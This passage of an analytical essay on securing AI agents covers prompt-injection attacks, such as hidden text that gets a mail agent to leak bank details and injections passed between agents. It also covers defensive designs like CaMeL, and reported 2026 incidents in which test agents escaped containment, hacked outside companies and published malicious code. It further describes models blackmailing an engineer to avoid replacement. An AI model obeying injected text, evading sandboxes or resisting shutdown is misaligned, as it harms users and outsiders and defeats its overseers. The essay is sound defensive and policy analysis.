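4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm sounds.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so investigators are slow to notice.

Much of this could have happened without AI, as it did with the backup account at the accountancy firm. But when the privileged component is an agent, the attacker can get it to carry out the attack by asking in plain English.

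The agencies want a central policy decision point to verify the agent's identity and authorisation for every request. In their example, the system behind a customer-support agent keeps reusing old permissions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses those permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves laterally to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A new check at each step could have stopped this, because the scheduling component did not need access to refunds.

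An engine that checks every payment might not have stopped the attack on the purchasing agent, because if the rules allow that agent to approve payments, the engine will approve them all. It needs a further rule, such as a spending limit or a requirement that each payment match an order placed by an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions need it. Agents should have only the privileges their job requires, and credentials that expire when the job is done. High-risk agents should run in separate domains, and no agent should be able to write to the logs.

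Above all, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing, since eliminating it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

### One email through several designs

The bookkeeper's agent would fail the agencies' test, because her mailbox is sensitive. Researchers have tried to design agents that could do such a job safely even if the model follows every injected instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

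Some of the patterns are too restrictive for the bookkeeper or solve a different problem. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so it couldn't read the supplier's message. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer, such as yes or no, that is too limited to carry an instruction. That would let her find every message containing an invoice, but not reply to one. Context minimisation removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. This guards against a malicious user, but the bookkeeper isn't malicious.

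In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it opens the message: read it, search the mailbox, reply to the sender. An instruction in the message to forward something to another address fails because forwarding isn't on the list. But the criminal is also the sender, so a better attack tells the agent to search for bank details and put them in the reply, which the plan allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede this weakness and add that the model could encode the details in non-printing characters. The bookkeeper would then see nothing wrong even if she read the reply before it went out.

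The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads the message. A quarantined model reads the message but has no tools. Its answer is stored under a label, which the privileged model can use to pass the answer along without reading it. The white text in the message therefore never reaches the model that controls the mailbox. However, the quarantined model drafts the reply, so it can still include the bank details if it has received them.

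Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further. The privileged model writes a short computer program for the whole task, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool. A policy might forbid sending anything derived from private email to someone who isn't authorised to read it. The interpreter would then block the reply with the bank details at the last step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which limits a program to permitted functions. If email is one of them, a hijacked model can still email secrets in a plausible message.

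Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it seemed an important advance and quoted a description of it as treating language models as untrusted components. His view is compatible with his 2010 essay against worst-case thinking, because the design applies a worst-case assumption to only one component, and does so to keep that component in use.

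CaMeL has a drawback too, because it can block legitimate replies. The invoice number that the supplier wants is also in the bookkeeper's private email. A policy strict enough to block the bank details would also block the invoice number, unless the bookkeeper approves sending it or somebody has recorded that this supplier may see its own invoices.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply without building an interpreter. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

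- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The bookkeeper's agent has all three, so she has to give one up. It could read email only from trusted senders, though a criminal using a real supplier's hijacked account would still get through. It could lose access to her private correspondence, but then it couldn't look up the invoice. The best choice for this job is probably to have it write drafts for her to approve. However, Meta warns that users may approve things blindly. Even a careful reader could miss the hidden characters.

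The rule also doesn't account for how much damage each property could do. A mailbox full of lunch invitations and one full of bank details both count as private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### When agents instruct other agents

These designs cover one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use one agent to assign work to several others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether CaMeL still works in that arrangement. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also worked on this study.

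Researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took the user's request, a database agent looked up records, and a notification agent sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text correctly, as data. The coordinator then asked the notification agent to send the summary to Julie and included the summary in the request. The notification agent treated everything in that request, including the planted text, as instructions from its user. It messaged Julie, then emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

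Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It resembles the airport terminal in the NIST document, and it is also a form of lateral movement, though text moves through the system instead of an intruder. The fix is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned.

Their benchmark was a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. They made 949 attack attempts on each model in each arrangement:

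| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With CaMeL and two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents used boundary laundering. The two-channel version stopped them all, though the researchers acknowledge that the interpreter can sometimes lose track of data that influenced a decision indirectly. An attacker who knew this might do better than the benchmark's attacks.

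### What the designs cost in usefulness

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that committing to a plan in advance would not hurt an email assistant in most uses. However, on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the rate fell by 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

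Most failures happened because the agent had to plan before seeing the data. If the supplier writes "see the attached list", an ordinary agent opens the attachment, but an agent running CaMeL can do so only if its program already allowed for one. Better models write programs that cover more of these cases, so such failures may continue to become less common.

The drop in task success caused by security policies may be harder to reduce. The 21.6 points don't include it, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching the policies on cut CaMeL's success to 18 of 48 tasks. Another system with similar policies fell from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks in a workplace-chat test. Its designers explained that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", as the bookkeeper's reply does.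 A more capable model can't solve this by planning better, because somebody has to approve the exception. Garby and colleagues built such approvals into their own design and recovered many of the lost tasks, with some loss of security.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. In its comparison, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 but let a small share of the attacks through. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL to their own test, so CaMeL may not have performed at its best.

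Filters that look for suspicious text can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In *CT0* (2026), one filter cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 attempts, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 tasks instead of 23. With a better filter, two attempts succeeded and the agent completed only one fewer task than with no filter. But the attempts used only two fixed attacks, and David C warns that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

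### Training models to resist

Supporters of training would rather teach the model to ignore planted instructions, so that it can still adapt to what it reads. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training and tested it on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Successful attacks fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks the model completed under attack rose from 25% to 32%. After a further round of training, no attacks in the test succeeded, and the model completed 28% of tasks. Unlike CaMeL, the training made the model safer and more useful, although it still failed most of the tasks.

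The results for GPT-5.5 support this view much more strongly. Without CaMeL, it completed 87% of ordinary tasks on the multi-agent benchmark and resisted all 949 attacks. On those figures, adding CaMeL to a GPT-5.5 agent would make it less useful and no more secure.

However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as general immunity, and cite a large public competition where people found successful attacks against every leading model they tried. A model can also have a low rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacks. This is probably why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell for few of them, since it completed only 28% of its ordinary tasks.

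Even taken at face value, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. At Claude Fable 5's measured rate of 1.5%, the chance would be 78%. But each attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed uses of tools, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works.

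He argues that injection may never be fully prevented, so nobody can guarantee that a model will resist it. But that is true whether the model fails once in a million attempts or once in three, and a company needs to know the failure rate to decide how much usefulness to give up. His argument therefore doesn't settle the dispute with the supporters of training. No number of failed attacks could refute his claim either, which was Herley's complaint about security advice in general.

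Engineers can test controls outside the model without knowing how often agents are hijacked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) skipped the injection and inserted the malicious action directly, as if it had succeeded, to see whether those controls would block the action. Like Microsoft's red-team exercises, this test stages the intrusion, so it can't show how often real hijackings occur.

Training and outside controls also work well together. CaMeL relies on the privileged model to write a program faithful to the user's request, so it offers little protection if that model misunderstands the request or pursues it too literally. For example, the model's own plan might include turning off security updates to avoid restarts. Better training might prevent that, and denying the agent permission to change the update settings would.

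### Is the agencies' advice proportionate?

The agencies say only that agents "may" behave unexpectedly, a milder premise than NIST's, where Rose and colleagues tell designers to assume that an attacker is present. The agencies also tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. This is proportionate defence, and it considers likelihood, which the NCSC's advice on securing accounts did not. Under this scheme, an agent that books meeting rooms can work alone because anyone can cancel a booking, but one that deletes records needs a person's approval.

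The limit to low-risk tasks is closer to a worst-case rule, because it applies however reliable the agent is and however much money it would save. The agencies also want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In an invented example where this makes sense, an agent that pays suppliers on its own saves a company $30,000 a year, but a serious failure would cost $400,000. If the agent only prepares the payments and an employee approves them, the yearly saving and the cost of a failure both fall to $20,000.

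If the yearly chance of a serious failure is 10%, the independent agent loses the company an average of $10,000 a year, while the supervised one earns it $18,000. If the chance is 1%, the independent agent earns more, averaging $26,000 against $19,800. The two are equal at about 2.6%, so the agencies' caution is proportionate for this company only if the chance is higher than that.

Nobody has published a reliable yearly figure for agents doing real work, and benchmark results range from 0% to 36% of attempts depending on the model. Given that uncertainty, supervising payments is sensible. Supervision would leave this company about $6,000 a year worse off if the true chance is 1%, but going without it would leave the company $28,000 a year worse off if the true chance is 10%. The same reasoning wouldn't justify supervising the room bookings.

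The agencies present their caution as necessary only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But they don't say what level of reliability would count as mature, so an organisation can't tell when to lift the limit. They could fix this by naming a failure rate, measured against attackers who adapt, below which an agent could take on a given class of task.

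## Whether AI developers should treat their own models as possible intruders

An organisation that installs somebody else's agent can limit it to low-risk tasks until the technology matures. A developer can't wait, because it has to run its model to find out what the model can do. Some researchers want developers to assume that a model may act against them. Others would match precautions to the model's measured abilities and the harm it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that nobody should build a system they have to defend themselves against.

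### An employee with a reason to cheat

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would behave like disloyal employees. Its researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into invented companies, according to the highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information and could send email without approval. The researchers then either threatened to replace the model with a newer version or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal.

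The best-known scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* came from an earlier test of Claude Opus 4 that Willison described. The model read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail him. In the larger study, models from every developer tested turned to such behaviour at least sometimes when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

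Nobody had planted instructions in these emails, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. But the researchers chose situations in which only misconduct would work, and employees rarely find compromising emails about the person about to dismiss them. The study shows that models from many developers can behave this way, but it can't show how often they would in ordinary work.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a model like this an "agentic insider threat", comparing it to an employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the employer's goals but passes every audit and does good work until something unusual happens. The survey's conclusion that no test before deployment can detect such a model is true by definition, because a model that failed the test wouldn't count as one. Like the claims Herley criticised,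 it can't be refuted, however many tests a model passes, and it doesn't help a developer estimate how common these models are. In 2026, models from two developers misbehaved while their developers were testing them.

### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May 2026, when the company began training several research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline in many training exercises, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They repaired the server and restarted the company's tests of hacking ability.

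One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They took over an application on Modal, a cloud platform, but found nothing useful. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

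Most of these agents already had the answer ExploitGym required. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first got onto the internet without permission. Mandiant's median dwell time for human intruders, the time from entry to detection, is 14 days. But a team had seen warning signs in May, so OpenAI's failure was partly that it failed to pass information on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

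Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main account of May and June, when the behaviour developed, is therefore OpenAI's own.

Anthropic checked its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models had internet access because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another,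 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it within an hour. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate probably underestimates how often a model will misuse an open connection, because the model may have had no such connection in many of the runs.

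Both developers had turned off or reduced some of their usual safeguards for these tests. Anthropic left out the filters and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse. Its models had been through their normal safety training, but that was not enough on its own. In a separate case in August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

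### What the developers changed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The company also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. It applied assume-breach to its own laboratory by beginning to build more isolated test environments, designed so that one compromised component would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

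OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. If there is a severe alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

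OpenAI is also changing the models. New training rewards them for recognising that a task is broken and for asking or stopping instead of cheating. Other exercises teach them to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to issue them.

In a later experiment, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. The tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is a large improvement, but a company that runs many agents could still face attacks. If one run in ten had led to an attack before, a hundredfold reduction would make it one in 1,000, and a company that ran 1,000 agents could still expect one attack.

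Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and set out its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. The company planned changes to containment, monitoring and the models, and new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

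So each company decided to restrict its models more tightly and to change how they behave. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported.

### Security levels matched to attackers

A developer doesn't need all of this for a model that can barely write a working program. The best-known attempt to match precautions to the danger concerns theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each designed for a more capable class of attacker than the last.

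RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The experts then helped estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. As a starting rule, RAND placed each protection at the lowest security level where the attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker.

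Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The last column gives the stage an organisation must have reached on CISA's scale of progress towards zero trust.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections | Zero-trust stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, a second proof of identity | Traditional |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys | Initial |
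| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, two independent layers of security | Advanced |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Optimal |

Level 5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn it into detailed requirements.

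RAND includes zero trust at every level, but a developer has to implement more of it as the attackers become more capable. The assumption of breach starts at level 3, where RAND writes that "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities", for example because the attacker is an employee or has studied the system for longer than its designers have. RAND therefore uses a worst-case assumption as one tool of proportionate defence. A developer first decides which attackers it needs to stop, and makes the assumption only if they are capable enough to justify it.

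The scores don't include how often anyone will attack, so a developer can't choose a level from them alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that applies the same approach to research secrets, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". RAND describes what a developer will probably need to stop a given attacker. The developer, or a government, still has to judge how much harm a thief could do with the model.

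Some of these protections would also work against a model that tried to copy itself. Suppose its weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets 20 gigabytes a day leave the building. A spy, an employee or the model itself would then need 100 days to copy them out. But the 2026 incidents did not require anyone to steal weights. The models attacked outside systems from computers where their developers or testers had put them, and RAND's levels were not designed to prevent that.

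Developers' own policies also tie precautions to a model's abilities. RAND observed in 2024 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did this in principle but had not yet set out concrete security measures. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 is more specific, covering all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more advanced Astra models, which may have critical hacking abilities, it also covers any other work with tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has separate goals for preventing the theft of models and for stopping them from causing harm on their own. Separate goals are useful because a company could reach RAND's fourth level and still have a test like those of 2026 go wrong.

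### Measuring a danger by running it

A threshold works only if somebody has measured the model, and in July the tests themselves caused the damage. OpenAI was running its hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards the models would need on release, and it reduced the safeguards during the tests for the same reason. A developer that waits for test results before taking precautions will have none in place during the test.

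RAND allows for this when it suggests applying security measures by default to potentially dangerous models that nobody has assessed yet. The default can be based on how earlier models performed rather than on the worst imaginable case. Suppose a developer's last five models solved 10, 14, 20, 27 and 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The largest jump was 13, so the developer could guard the next test as if the new model could solve at least 53. The model might solve more, so a cautious developer would add a margin, but the test can still correct the estimate.

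Invented figures can also give a rough comparison of the costs. If isolating and monitoring a round of tests costs an extra $200,000, and an incident like July's costs $20 million in damage and delayed research, the precautions break even by preventing one incident in every 100 rounds. Two leading developers had such incidents within about four months of each other, so one in 100 doesn't look like an extreme assumption.

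### A system that doesn't look for a way out

Yudkowsky would object that this calculation starts too late. Under his *Non-Adversarial Principle*, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to guard it. If they don't want the AI to act on the internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't do so even with a connection.

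His reason is that an AI plans by searching through possible actions. If it searches for an escape and finds none, its developers are safe only because they blocked every route it considered. They can't be confident that they will always do this, because it may consider routes no person has thought of. Even if the search fails, they have used computing power on a program that was looking for ways to defeat them. He compares this to building a toaster with a heating element for the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it.

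*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) turns the idea into a thought experiment in which the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be harmful, the AI is safe now only because it lacks knowledge and power, and its designers should treat that as a bug. The test applies even though the AI will never be omnipotent. Similarly, if NASA found that its software would blow up a rocket when four planets lined up, its engineers would fix the software even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century.

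The test favours some designs over others. A pause button is safe only if the programmers notice a new ability in time to press it. Yudkowsky prefers a system that detects its own new abilities and pauses until somebody approves them. He also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because if a system suddenly gains many new options, they won't be on the permitted list.

Rose and colleagues assume nearly the worst about the attacker's position, but not about anything else. The omnipotence test assumes the worst about position, capability and knowledge, so the result depends entirely on the attacker's aim.

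Yudkowsky wants designers to aim for an AI that would not escape even if it could, then assume they have failed and add barriers that would hold against an AI with realistic powers. He would still keep an AI under development off the internet, for example. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but engineers don't treat the shell as a reason to accept a core they expect to melt. Likewise, he wants developers to take precautions against their own models, but objects when they use those precautions as an excuse for a model that would escape if it could.

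The July incident supports him on one important point. During the training of a predecessor of the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training reinforced this behaviour. By his rule, OpenAI should have treated that as a failure immediately, weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed. Fixing it then would also have taken much less work.

But nobody knows how to build a system that follows the rule. *Non-Adversarial Principle* calls this a major open problem. An AI told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's switched off, and almost any other goal gives an AI a similar reason to resist shutdown. A search people want may also include searches they don't want. OpenAI told its agents to look for weaknesses in particular pieces of software, and they went on to search everything nearby.

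Nobody can run the omnipotence test either. A single escape attempt would show that a model fails, but good behaviour at ordinary levels of power can't show that it would pass. A developer who made passing a condition of building anything would have to stop work on models like those involved in July. A developer who carries on anyway has to rely heavily on the barriers that Yudkowsky regards as a fallback.

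### Defences in the rest of society

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the main defences should be outside the developer. They say a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. They therefore see email filters, browsers and staff training as the best protection. They think the same kinds of defence would limit the harm from a model that acted against its developer's intentions.

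Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They think this could happen much as it did early in 2025, when astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and further measurements removed the doubt. They also argue that a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

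Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also challenges proportionate defence, which requires a reliable probability to multiply by the loss. They say that AI catastrophes have neither comparable past cases nor a precise model from which to estimate one. Forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help no matter whose estimate is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their objection is convincing for events that have never happened, but weaker for escapes during tests, because developers can now count both the incidents and the test runs.

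The 2026 incidents support parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The failures came to light in tests, and OpenAI responded with a shutdown and redesign. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alarm went off, so a defence downstream of the model worked. However, at least two of the organisations Claude entered noticed nothing, and the tests meant to reveal problems safely harmed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents were ineffective, in that they gained no points, but they also broke into another company.

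The two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson had argued that AI was abnormal enough to justify restricting what companies can release. They answer that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids need help in the meantime to find and repair their weaknesses. They suggest that governments have neglected this work because it takes new laws, money and cooperation between many bodies, while restricting a few companies takes only an order from the president.

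This amounts to assuming breach for a whole society. It assumes that some dangerous model will escape or fall into the wrong hands, so everyone should be ready to limit the damage. It also shifts costs from the developer to everyone else. Suppose a developer could prevent an incident by spending $1 million on monitoring, while 10,000 organisations would each have to spend $1,000 to protect themselves. Leaving the problem to the organisations would cost $10 million, ten times as much. But neither kind of spending replaces the other, because the organisations need most of those defences against human criminals anyway, and the developer's monitoring doesn't cover other companies' models.

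### How far a model resembles an intruder

Assume-breach was designed for human attackers, and some of its methods depend on facts about them that aren't true of a model. When the accountancy firm finds an intruder, it can cancel the stolen password, rebuild the affected machines and expect the intruder to be gone. OpenAI tried much the same thing in early July, removing the exposed credentials and rebuilding the server. But each new run of the model had the same habits, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again.

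OpenAI had to withdraw the model to evict it, and even that might not have been enough, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had joined in. But a developer has powers over its model that no firm has over a human intruder. It can stop every copy under its control at once, read much of the model's reasoning and train it to behave differently.

Copies of a model also fail together in a way that employees don't. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dishonest, there is a 63% chance that at least one is dishonest and less than a one-in-a-million chance that ten or more are. If the company instead runs 1,000 identical copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious hidden flaw, it will probably have no trouble, but if the model is flawed, all 1,000 copies share the flaw and may steal. A rule that two agents must approve a payment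 gives much less protection when both are copies of the same model.

The July agents fell between these extremes. They ran the same model, but some read the others' messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Copies given different tasks and information can behave differently, so a second copy is still a useful check, though less useful than a second person.

A defender loses nothing by cutting off an intruder, because the intruder's access was never any use to the company. But a model needs its access to do the work the company has it for. OpenAI's agents, for example, misused a server that was there so that they could install software they needed. Under least privilege, a model has to keep such access, just as the personnel officer keeps access to her staff database. More valuable jobs are likely to require more dangerous access.

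AI models also improve faster than most threat models change. The accountancy firm can plan for roughly the same criminals next year. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before July, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a barrier will hold against the next model. OpenAI responds by continually attacking its own barriers, with help from its models. Its monitoring rule applies to models of "GPT-5.6 Sol capability or higher", so it covers every stronger model without amendment.

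The comparison is weakest on intent, because a company can assume that a burglar is hostile but cannot assume the same of a model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while an internal Anthropic model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had written "GO".

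A barrier should stop private data from leaving whatever the sender's motive. But intent matters when the developer decides what to do next, because it can only keep a spy out, but may be able to teach a model that another agent's "GO" is not permission. Treating every agent as hostile would also forgo help from the ones that refused. They had read the messages and recognised that an attack was under way, so OpenAI might have heard about the break-in from them if it had given them a way to report it and trained them to do so.
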